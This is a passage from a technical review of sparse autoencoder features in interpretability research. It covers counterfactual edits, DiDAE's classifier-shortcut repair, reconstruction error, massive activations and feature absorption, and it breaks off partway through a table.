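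The penalty in the last row is the squared distance from the original code, so this variant is closest to a counterfactual search. It did about as well on the mazes but failed on a second task. In that task, Phi-3-mini had to comment on C++ programs at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Without steering, the model's output is strongly biased towards the level "evaluate". With the penalty, 80–84% of the comments had the intended level when the target was "evaluate", but only 2–16% did for the other five levels, depending on the level and on which of two language models judged the text. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas conclude that the penalty kept the search from reaching more distant classes. Without the penalty, the average success rate was 25–27%, compared with about 21% for gradient search on the query vectors.

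Some evidence suggests that sparsity reduces side effects. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared their SAEs with autoencoders trained with a squared penalty instead of an L1 penalty, and measured how far the search moved the code relative to the classes it was not aiming for. This drift was up to 4.9 times larger with the squared penalty. However, they measured drift in the code, which doesn't show what else changed in the text. On TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of truthful answers, they reported gradient search only on the query vectors themselves, so those good results don't support using SAE features.

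### A threshold for suppression

Sometimes a person can guess which concept affects a decision. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes a face classifier that mistook some men for women. Raising the scores of concepts such as "beard" and "Adam's apple" by hand corrected the prediction. Without such a guess, one can measure how strongly the decision depends on each candidate feature.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, does this for the feature most strongly associated with each class. The method changes the classifier's weights, not the activation. It shrinks each weight according to the size of the matching entry of the feature's atom:

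$$w'_i = w_i\,\max\big(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|v_{k,i}|\big)$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the class score (without its constant term) falls, and the critical value $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ is the one at which it reaches zero. As long as no weight has shrunk to zero, it is

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i |v_{k,i}|\,w_i x_i}$$

Like the boundary step, this is a score divided by its sensitivity to the edit. In the two-atom example, the value for feature 1 is $1.7/2.6 = 0.65$. The denominator is 2.6 because the edit shrinks everything the classifier reads from the first entry, including the 0.6 that comes from feature 2. This kind of weight edit therefore also affects other features that use the same entries.

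Flovik tested SALVE on ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, and on a vision transformer, both fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of objects. ResNet-18 classified a picture with a church and a golf ball as "church". Suppressing the church feature changed the classification to "golf ball". Over the whole test set, the same edit reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. This explanation is fairly trivial, because a feature for the predicted class is nearly equivalent to the prediction. Suppressing a feature for towers was more informative. It made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but hardly affected its accuracy on churches.

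The formula was reasonably accurate for ResNet-18, but its estimate for the vision transformer was much too low because many weights reached zero before the class score did. The decision can also change before the score reaches zero if another class overtakes the original one, as typically happened in the vision transformer. The threshold therefore measures how much suppression is needed to remove the evidence for a class. Finding the smallest edit that changes the decision requires comparing classes.

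### A sparsity penalty on an image search

An SAE can also influence a search that doesn't use its features as coordinates. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (Carlyn and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to search the latent space of an image autoencoder. An initial search of at most 25 steps shows which parts of the image matter most. The main search then changes only those parts and stops as soon as the classifier predicts the target class. An optional loss based on an SAE encourages sparse changes.

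The evaluation used COUT, a score that is higher when a small part of the changed pixels accounts for most of the change in the classifier's output. Adding the SAE loss had these effects on face classifiers:

| Dataset and task | COUT without the SAE loss | COUT with it | Decisions changed without it | Decisions changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 0.70 | 0.76 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
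| CelebA, age | 0.75 | 0.82 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 0.79 | 0.88 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 0.64 | 0.62 | 99.9% | 97.7% |

The loss helped on three tasks and slightly hurt on CelebA-HQ age. A competing method without an SAE scored 0.80 on that task and 0.87 on the CelebA smile task, so an SAE isn't necessary for a high score. COUT measures how many pixels change rather than how many concepts. Adding glasses changes many pixels but only one concept, while a small edit around the mouth could change several concepts.

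### DiDAE's bounded edits

DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder) searches along dictionary directions and turns each edit into a picture. The first version of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) left SAEs to future work and set no range limits. One of its edits reversed the sign of a coefficient. Another took twice the step needed to reach the decision boundary, so that the classifier's score changed sign but kept its size. In the two-atom example, this second edit would move feature 1 from 2 to −1.4 or feature 2 from 1 to 18. Negative values were normal for that version's dictionaries, but a ReLU SAE can't produce them.

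In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues added range limits and SAEs in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method starts with an image encoder with fixed weights. For ordinary photographs, the encoder is CLIP, which turns each image into one vector $x$. A dictionary supplies the atoms and coefficients of $x$. The dictionary can be an SAE, a set of directions fitted to labels, or the directions of greatest variance in the data, which singular value decomposition (SVD) finds.

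The classifier being explained can be a separate network from the encoder. DiDAE approximates it with a linear function of the encoder's vector, $P(x) = w\cdot x + t$, fitted to the difference between the classifier's scores for the two classes. For each feature, the sign of $w\cdot v_k$ shows whether raising or lowering the coefficient brings the decision closer to changing. DiDAE then sets the coefficient to the end of its observed range in that direction, $c_k^{\min}$ or $c_k^{\max}$, and adds only the resulting change to the encoder's vector, which preserves the reconstruction error.

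The boundary step (with $P(x)$ as the score) serves only to test the edit, which counts as a "latent flip" if it is at least as long as $|\delta^*_k|$. Suppose feature 1 in the two-atom example has been observed between 0 and 4. DiDAE sets it to 0, although a value just below 0.3 would be enough. When it raises feature 2 to a value of 3, the decision stays the same.

DiDAE thus looks for features that can change the decision, but it doesn't look for the smallest sufficient value. Larger edits have the advantage of being visible. In a comparison on faces with a labelled dictionary, setting the coefficient to zero barely changed the picture, while reversing its sign and making it at least four times as large gave unrealistic images. Moving it to the observed limit avoided both problems. Bender and colleagues point out, though, that this guarantees a realistic value only for that one coefficient.

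With an SAE, a single feature often can't reach the boundary within its range. DiDAE can then make a pair edit, which lowers feature $a$ to its minimum and raises feature $b$ to its maximum:

$$x' = x + (c_a^{\min} - c_a)\,v_a + (c_b^{\max} - c_b)\,v_b$$

Such a pair can replace one thing with another, for example the rocks behind a lizard with grass.

### Choosing candidates and checking them

Trying all 6,144 features of a public SAE on every image would be slow, so DiDAE first selects candidates with lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. Let $y_i$ be the classifier's score difference on image $i$, and let $a_i$ contain the dot products of the image's vector, minus the average vector, with all the atoms. The regression solves

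$$\min_{\beta,\,t}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\beta\cdot a_i + t - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

and the features with non-zero weights in $\beta$ become the candidates. The same weights define the linear approximation, with $w = V\beta$.

The inputs $a_i$ are projections, not the SAE's coefficients, so each one includes contributions from overlapping atoms (in the two-atom example, the projections are 2.6 and 2.28, while the coefficients are 2 and 1). Lasso may therefore select a feature because it overlaps with the one that matters. When several inputs are strongly correlated, Lasso also tends to keep one and drop the others, so a dropped feature may still be relevant.

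The candidates then go through a stricter test, in which a diffusion model turns each latent flip into a picture. Bender and colleagues trained this model to draw images from the encoder's vectors. To preserve the original image, DiDAE first works out the noise the diffusion model would need at every step to reproduce it, then repeats the steps with the same noise and the edited vector. Any visible difference then comes from the edit and the way the diffusion model draws it.

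The real classifier then classifies the new picture. If its decision changes, DiDAE encodes the picture again and checks whether the coefficient moved in the intended direction. DiDAE counts the edit as a verified flip only if it did, and ranks the features by their number of verified flips. Checking the coefficient catches images in which the decision changed but the edit didn't appear. It doesn't test whether the coefficient reached the intended value or whether other coefficients stayed the same.

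The check made a large difference in an experiment with fireboats and lifeboats. Many photographs of fireboats show a jet of water, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Bender and colleagues strengthened this shortcut by keeping only training images of fireboats where the SAE's water-jet feature was active and lifeboats where it was inactive. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of the encoder DINOv3, then used the SAE trained on CLIP to search for the classifier's shortcuts.

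The water-jet feature had 444 latent flips. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the resulting pictures, and 92 of those passed the second check. A feature that an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 latent flips, the second-highest number, but only 4 verified ones. A search that stopped at the linear approximation would have made this feature very prominent in the explanation.

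The search ranked the water jet first, which is a useful check of the procedure, but this was an easy case. The researchers had used the same feature to create the shortcut, so they already knew that a single feature matched it. A natural shortcut might be spread over several features, none of which could change the decision alone.

A comparison of freight cars and passenger cars provided a less artificial test. The feature most active on the images represented trains in general, so it doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two classes apart. DiDAE ranked a feature named "bin" first, followed by "tracks" and "graffiti". An earlier study had already found the graffiti shortcut, but the tracks shortcut was new. The pictures also showed that the names were inaccurate. Editing "bin" changed the body of the car, and "tracks" stood for a central view along receding rails, often without any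 car. The classifier labelled these empty tracks as a freight car.

### Using the counterfactuals to repair classifiers

A counterfactual can reveal a shortcut by changing the decision without changing the object that should determine it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows a smile classifier whose answer changes when a watermark becomes more visible, even though the mouth stays the same. Bender and colleagues use such images to repair the classifier. A judge, either a person or a classifier trained without the shortcut, picks out the images in which only the unwanted cue changed. They then add these images to the training set with their original labels and train the classifier on them.

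The main measure is the average accuracy over all combinations of class and unwanted cue, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. "Gain" is the percentage of the gap between the old accuracy and 100% that the repair closes. For example, going from 74% to 87% closes half the gap. The next table shows the type of dictionary behind each result:

| Dataset | Task | Unwanted cue | Dictionary | Gain |
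|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | Labelled | 77.0 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Labelled | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue sample | Hospital | SAE, 1,024 features | 35.0 |
| Sparse Numbers | Whether "128" appears in the image | The number 713 | SAE, 1,000 features | 48.7 |
| NICO++ | Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | SAE, 6,144 features | 16.3 |
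| ImageNet | Freight or passenger car | Rail tracks | SAE, 6,144 features | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | SAE, 6,144 features | 58.4 |

In a single-run comparison on Square, an SVD dictionary did about as well as the labelled one, with a Gain of 78.2 against 79.2. However, two of the SVD directions mixed horizontal and vertical position, which is the ambiguity described in the rotation argument.

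The results for Square and CelebA show that bounded edits along labelled directions work well, but they aren't evidence of how well SAEs work. The headline speed also comes from Square, where DiDAE made about 48 counterfactuals per second, over 2,000 times as many as SCE, the gradient-based method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. On Camelyon17, where DiDAE used an SAE and a larger image generator, it made 0.35 per second, about 17 times as many as SCE.

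Camelyon17 is also the only SAE dataset on which Bender and colleagues compared the quality of DiDAE's counterfactuals with those from other methods. DiDAE edited only the two features with the largest weight in the linear approximation. For 58.3% of the images, at least one edit changed both the classifier's decision and that of a separately trained copy, compared with 43.0% for SCE. The copy is meant to filter out edits that work only because of a quirk of one network. DiDAE's Gain averaged 35.0 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 22.2 for SCE in a single run.

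Those two features produced very similar changes. Bender and colleagues measured how each edit affected the probability of a tumour and the intensity of the tissue stain, then compared the directions of the two changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical directions. It was 0.28 with the labelled dictionary on CelebA, but that comparison favours the labelled dictionary because the researchers had used the same labels to train the network that measured the changes. The SAE edits were useful for repair, but they did not provide two clearly separate explanations.

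On Sparse Numbers, separation was much better. Each image shows four three-digit numbers on average, and switching off one feature removed one number and left the others in place. But Bender and colleagues had trained the encoder to recognise these numbers, which made it likely that each one had its own direction. They also kept only examples where re-encoding confirmed that only the chosen feature had switched off. When they planted a shortcut, the correct number and the misleading one took the top two places in the ranking, and no other feature produced a verified flip. The repair raised average accuracy from 74% to 87%.

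For crocodiles and lizards, the SAE repair raised accuracy from 57% to 64%. Its Gain was 16.3, compared with 10.7 for the best of four methods that use labels for the unwanted cue. DiDAE didn't need those labels, but it relied on a classifier trained without the shortcut to evaluate its pictures, and a user may not have such a classifier. On the ImageNet tasks, the first author judged the features by eye.

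The fireboat classifier's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came on images without a water jet, where a classifier that relies on the jet should make its mistakes. Accuracy on those images rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. The freight-car result is weaker because accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.2%, and the classifier had made just two mistakes on the 45 test images with tracks before the repair.

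Bender and colleagues used labelled dictionaries to repair a linear classifier on the encoder's output, either by retraining it with edited images or by removing a direction from the encoder's vector. On CelebA, retraining with counterfactuals gave a Gain of 70.6, while removing the gender direction gave 22.6. They attribute the difference to redundant directions that carry the same concept. An edited image changes all of these directions together, which helps with repair but means that a changed decision can't be credited to the edited feature alone.

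### Where the search falls short

A decision may also depend on two cues. The CelebA classifier relied about equally on hair colour and gender. When DiDAE changed one, the other still favoured the original class, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. A failed single-feature edit therefore doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. Editing two features together can help, but it changes more of the image and makes it harder to tell how much each feature contributed.

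Bender and colleagues also stress that the method depends on its dictionary. If a feature doesn't match a concept people recognise, DiDAE can reproduce the same edit reliably without making it understandable. Several ImageNet features had verified flips but names too vague to act on. A study in which people judge unselected counterfactuals without knowing the method has not yet been done. It matters because a pattern that fools both the classifier and its copy would pass the automatic tests even if it meant nothing to people.

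Minimal edits were hardest on ImageNet. Many edits that flipped the decision in latent space no longer did so once the diffusion model rendered the image, and those that still worked often changed much more than the intended feature. Adding "tracks", for instance, often rearranged the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the cause is the much greater variety of train photographs compared with portraits. Moving in a straight line from one kind of scene may end between two kinds, forcing the diffusion model to jump to another. When the car, viewpoint and background all change along with the rails, the classifier still treats the image differently, but we can't tell whether the rails alone would have been enough.

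## Reconstruction error in the explanation

An SAE's features rarely add up to the whole activation, so anyone editing them must also decide what to do with the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. A clamp can drop or keep it, and a patch can also replace it with the contrast input's error. Because $\varepsilon$ has no label, an explanation that lists features leaves out whatever $\varepsilon$ contributes to the outcome.

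### Drop it, keep it or patch it

One formula covers all three policies:

$$x' = \sum_k c'_k v_k + b + \varepsilon'$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is zero if the experimenter drops the error, $\varepsilon$ if they keep the factual input's error, and $\bar\varepsilon$ if they patch in the contrast input's error.

In the two-atom example, the factual input has coefficients 2 and 1, the error $(0,\ 0.1)$ and a score of 1.7, which means class A. Let the contrast input have coefficients 0 and 1 and the error $(0.1,\ 0.5)$. Its activation is $(0.7,\ 1.3)$, which scores −0.6 and belongs to class B. Only feature 1 has a different coefficient, so the edit sets it to 0:

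| Policy | Edited activation | Score | Change from 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the error | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Keep the factual error | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Patch the contrast error | (0.7, 1.3) | −0.6 | −2.3 |

All three edits change the decision to B, and all three would lead to the same explanation, that the decision depended on feature 1.

Dropping the reconstruction error hides an unintended change, because decoding alone moves the score from 1.7 to 1.8. If the class boundary were at 1.75 instead of 0, the class would change without any edit. Comparing edits with a decoded but unedited baseline removes this effect from the measurement, but the explanation then describes the model's decision on the reconstruction, which may differ from the decision the user asked about.

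Keeping the factual reconstruction error reproduces the unedited run exactly, but it hides any difference between the inputs that lies in their reconstruction errors. If the boundary were at −0.5, the contrast input would still belong to class B, but the edited activation, at −0.3, would stay in class A. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't affect the decision.

Patching the error solves that problem, and here it reproduces the contrast activation exactly. However, the edit can then succeed because of a change that the explanation doesn't name. With the boundary at −0.5, the score would move into class B only with the change in the error, but the explanation would attribute the move entirely to feature 1.

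### Dividing an effect between features and error

For a linear score, the total difference splits into a part from the features and a part from the error:

$$w\cdot(\bar x - x) = \sum_k (\bar c_k - c_k)\,w\cdot v_k + w\cdot(\bar\varepsilon - \varepsilon)$$

In the example, this is $-2.3 = -2.0 - 0.3$, so the listed features don't account for 13% of the effect. Reporting that percentage next to the list would show how much it leaves out. If the two parts have opposite signs, reporting both numbers is clearer than reporting a percentage.

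When the rest of the model is not linear, the split can depend on the order of patching. Suppose the next layer passes on only positive scores, so that the output is $\max(w\cdot x,\ 0)$. The output falls from 1.7 on the factual input to 0 on the contrast input. If the experimenter patches the feature first, it accounts for the whole fall, and patching the error afterwards changes nothing. If they patch the error first, the output falls to 1.4, so the error accounts for 18% of the fall. Running both orders therefore gives a range for the error's share, in this case 0 to 18%.

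A small error can have a fairly large effect on the score. In the example, the factual error makes up 0.13% of the activation's squared length, but its contribution to the score is 6% as large as the score itself.

### Comparisons with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much SAE reconstruction error affects the language model GPT-2 small. He replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points. Gurnee called the errors pathological because their effect was much larger than their size would suggest.

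Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to a direction chosen uniformly at random than to one that reflects this variation. They therefore drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between them as the random direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations. They avoided differences that involve the activation being replaced, because subtracting part of that activation has an unusually large effect.

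Compared with these baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. In layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences, while in other layers their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. Dropping the error is still a substantial intervention, because it disturbs the predictions about as much as adding an equally long mixture of properties taken from unrelated text.

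End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions, either as well as or instead of the activation. Their reconstruction errors can be large and still barely change the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. A reconstruction that barely changes the output before editing may therefore behave quite differently from the original activation once an edit pushes it further.

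### How predictable the error is

An SAE's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ can be partly predicted from the activation $x$, so it is not independent random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 activations to make $Bx$ as close as possible to $\varepsilon$, then tested it on about 97,000 others. Across SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, this linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, with 70–95% of its variance explained.

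One possible explanation is shrinkage, an SAE's tendency to make its reconstructions too short. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the main reason, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features the SAE has not yet learned. To test this, they trained one new SAE on that part and another on the rest. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained and the second 59%. Features from the first also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences support the idea but are too small to show that the two parts contain entirely different things.

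Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly were usually difficult for large ones too. In the middle layers, when the number of active features was held fixed, the variance that neither the SAE nor the linear prediction explained stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. A better search for the coefficients, using the same atoms, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the variance that both missed almost unchanged.

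Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. No portion of $\varepsilon$ is therefore obviously safe to discard as noise.

The error's predictability also makes keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed a problem. If the error usually changes with the activation, an edit that changes only the features can create a combination of features and error that real inputs seldom produce.

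### Error nodes in circuit studies

A circuit study tries to find a small part of a model that accounts for a behaviour. Marks and colleagues give each SAE error its own node in the circuit and estimate its effect as they do for features. This shows how much of the behaviour passes through unlabelled parts. It can also make a circuit look simpler than it is, because an error node in Pythia-70M stands for a vector of 512 numbers, while a feature node stands for a single coefficient.

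To check a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure what remains of the behaviour. With $m$ as the output measure, $M$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the empty circuit, faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, faithfulness fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP blocks lowered it less. This is plausible because the residual stream carries the combined output of all earlier layers.

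Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues followed this up on Gemma-2-2B in a preliminary report, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". At the last token, they replaced the residual-stream errors with their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to 0.75–0.85. The model seems to need something in the errors to compute those later features.

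This may be because the errors contain features that the SAEs missed, or intermediate results that only become a recognisable feature after several layers. Or averaging the errors may simply produce unnatural activations that the later layers can't process properly. But patching an error node from the contrast sentence made the model favour the other verb form. An error that only kept activations in their normal range probably wouldn't do this, so at least some of the errors probably carry information about the prompt.

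In the report, linear classifiers trained on the errors also detected concepts well, such as whether a statement about a city was true, so $\varepsilon$ still contains information about named concepts. The classifiers at first seemed to work even better on the errors than on the full activations, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method. Editing the activation along a truth direction found in the errors was also less effective at changing the answer. A concept can therefore be readable in the error even if the error is not the main place where the model uses it.

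Other circuit methods have the same difficulty. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Its error nodes contain the difference between the predicted and true outputs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its influence comes from error nodes. A counterfactual search over the graph's labelled nodes would miss those mechanisms too.

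### Why a good average can mislead

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

Reconstruction error is an average over many tokens, so it depends heavily on the largest activations. In many models, a few tokens have "massive activations", which are ten to a hundred times as long as those of other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) examines how they affect reconstruction error.

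Massive activations can place most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the FVU splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where "content" means all the variance outside PC1. An SAE usually reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. In the image encoder DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance of the patch activations. An SAE that leaves 34.3% of the content variance unexplained therefore has a total FVU of only $0.038 \times 0.343 = 0.013$, or 1.3%.

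Language models show the same effect to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of variance that standard SAEs left unexplained:

| Model | All variance | Variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 1.3 | 34.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9 | 22.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4 | 19.8 |

For counterfactuals, the second column is usually more relevant. Massive activations can be mostly independent of the input, so differences between a factual and a contrast input tend to lie outside PC1. The SAE's reconstruction is missing about a third of the variance that distinguishes ordinary inputs, but someone who reads that the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance might reasonably ignore its error.

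Not every SAE has this problem. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the Llama Scope SAEs and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the content FVU was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it, which prevents a few long vectors from dominating. In DINOv2, adding "register" tokens, where the model can store intermediate results, reduced PC1's share to about 4% and nearly closed the gap.

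An average can also make an SAE look worse than it is on ordinary text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error in layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B. In layer 7, a Qwen-Scope SAE with 50 active features had an FVU of 102%, worse than always guessing the average activation, but removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms reduced it to 24%. In layer 18, the average made the SAE look better than it was, and removing a similar share of tokens raised the FVU from 23% to 33%. For a counterfactual about one input, it is better to measure the error on that input, at the tokens the edit will change.

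Massive activations can also mislead a search for features to edit. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and an SAE rebuilds the activation $(8,\ 0)$ from the atoms $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, each with coefficient 5. The vertical parts cancel. Setting the first coefficient to zero leaves $(4,\ -3)$, so the edit introduces a vertical component. The feature then seems important because removing it breaks the cancellation, whether or not it matches a relevant concept.

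*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested the consequences with subject–verb agreement. The procedure chose five of the 50 features with the largest effects and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if it also left the preference unchanged in a control, where the contrast sentence changed a noun other than the subject. No edits succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B with the standard ranking. Leaving out features that overlap with PC1 raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. On Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the rate was 64–65% with either ranking.

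A more thorough remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the content error by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. The decomposition then has two unlabelled parts, PC1 and $\varepsilon$, and an experimenter who patches between inputs has to decide what to do with both.

### Does keeping the error make an edit exact?

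The main reason to keep $\varepsilon$ is that the activation then stays the same until the experimenter changes a coefficient. This makes the edit exact as a statement about atoms, namely that subtracting $2v_1$ from this activation changes the decision. But people usually want an explanation in terms of concepts, and an atom's coefficient may capture only part of its concept.

Shrinkage gives a simple example. When an activation is exactly $a$ times one atom $v$, an L1 penalty of strength $\alpha$ lowers the coefficient to $c = a - \alpha/2$, and the missing part becomes the error, $\varepsilon = (\alpha/2)\,v$. Setting the coefficient to zero while keeping the error produces

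$$x' = x - c\,v = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,v$$

Switching the feature off completely still leaves some of the concept in place. With $a = 2.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the coefficient is 2, so the edit leaves 0.2. A decoded edit would remove this remainder, but it would also remove everything else in the reconstruction error.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that prevent an optimal dictionary from learning concepts too similar to patterns it leaves in the error. If a pattern in the error closely follows a learned feature, adjusting that feature would usually lower the SAE's loss. But a concept can stay in the error of an optimal dictionary if it varies widely while each learned feature is off. The conditions can also fail on unfamiliar data. In the paper's tests on computer code, SAEs trained on web text left structure related to whitespace in the error that they could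 usefully have captured.

One way to test for leftover information is to delete the reconstruction and keep only the error. The 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* did this for the name-completion task by replacing each activation with

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x] + \varepsilon$$

If the error contains nothing useful for the task, removing the reconstruction from the activation should hurt the model as much as replacing the whole activation with its average. In this test and its counterpart, which keeps only the reconstruction, SAEs trained on the task did worse than dictionaries built from labels, and SAEs trained on web text did worse still. However, feature edits meant to change a name or its position worked better when they started from the real activation, which includes the error, than when they started from the reconstruction.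 The error could still contain part of the answer.

The agreement experiments of Marks and colleagues also support keeping the reconstruction error. Ablating only a few features from a circuit eliminated Pythia-70M's performance even with all the SAE errors left in place, so the errors could not sustain the behaviour without those features.

If an edit that keeps the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ changes a decision, that is good evidence that changing the chosen coefficients was enough in that context. A failed edit is harder to interpret because the concept may still be present in the error. If a suitable contrast input exists, the experimenter can repeat the edit with that input's error in place of $\varepsilon$. If only the second edit changes the decision, changing the features was not enough, and the explanation should include the error as an unnamed part of the cause.

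## Feature splitting, absorption and dictionaries that disagree

Even if an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, its features could still give a misleading explanation. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and the smallest edit that changes a decision depends on which one the experimenter uses.

### Counting features in small and large dictionaries

Feature splitting is the best-known difference between small and large dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an example with base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

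Suppose a spam filter blocks a message that contains base64 text, and would let it through if either the base64 concept or both the unknown sender and urgent tone concepts were removed. Removing base64 from the whole message requires clamping one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one, while removing sender and tone requires clamping two features in either. A search for the fewest changed features therefore selects base64 with the small dictionary and sender and tone with the large one, giving different explanations for the same filter's decision.

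Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts, which may lower the count. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" feature is sparser than "blue" plus "square". Starting from a blue square, the number of features that have to change is:

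| New object | Six separate features | Nine combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle | 4 | 2 |

With combined features, changing the colour alone means changing as many features as changing both colour and shape. Measuring the edit by its length in activation space avoids this problem. If the model represents each colour and shape by a perpendicular direction of length 1, changing the colour moves the activation by 1.41 and changing both moves it by 2, whichever dictionary is used. But a search that minimises only length tends to combine many small changes, which counting features was meant to prevent.

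### How a general feature falls silent

Feature absorption does more damage, because the general feature keeps a plausible label while failing to activate on some of the inputs the label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

Let $p$ be the direction in which a language model represents that a word starts with S, and let $s$ be the direction for the word "short". Assume that they are perpendicular and have length 1. The token "short" then has the activation $p + s$. A dictionary with the atoms $p$ and $s$ rebuilds it with two coefficients of 1, at an L1 cost of 2. A dictionary with the atoms $p$ and $a = (p+s)/\sqrt 2$ needs only one feature:

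$$p + s = \sqrt 2\, a$$

The L1 penalty is now 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second dictionary has the lower training loss. It does no worse on other words, because "short" always starts with S and the SAE never has to rebuild $s$ without $p$. The encoder only has to keep the general S feature at zero on "short", which it can do by taking the dot product of its input with $p - s$. This gives 1 for a word that contributes $p$ alone and 0 for $p + s$.

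Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty also rewards partial steps in this direction. Let the specific atom point along $s + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). With atoms of length 1, the cost of rebuilding "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore has a reason to continue until the general feature is completely silent.

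Clamping then has the following effects on the token "short":

| Edit | Activation | Letter information (along $p$) | Word information (along $s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $p + s$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set the general S feature to 0 | $p + s$ | 1 | 1 |
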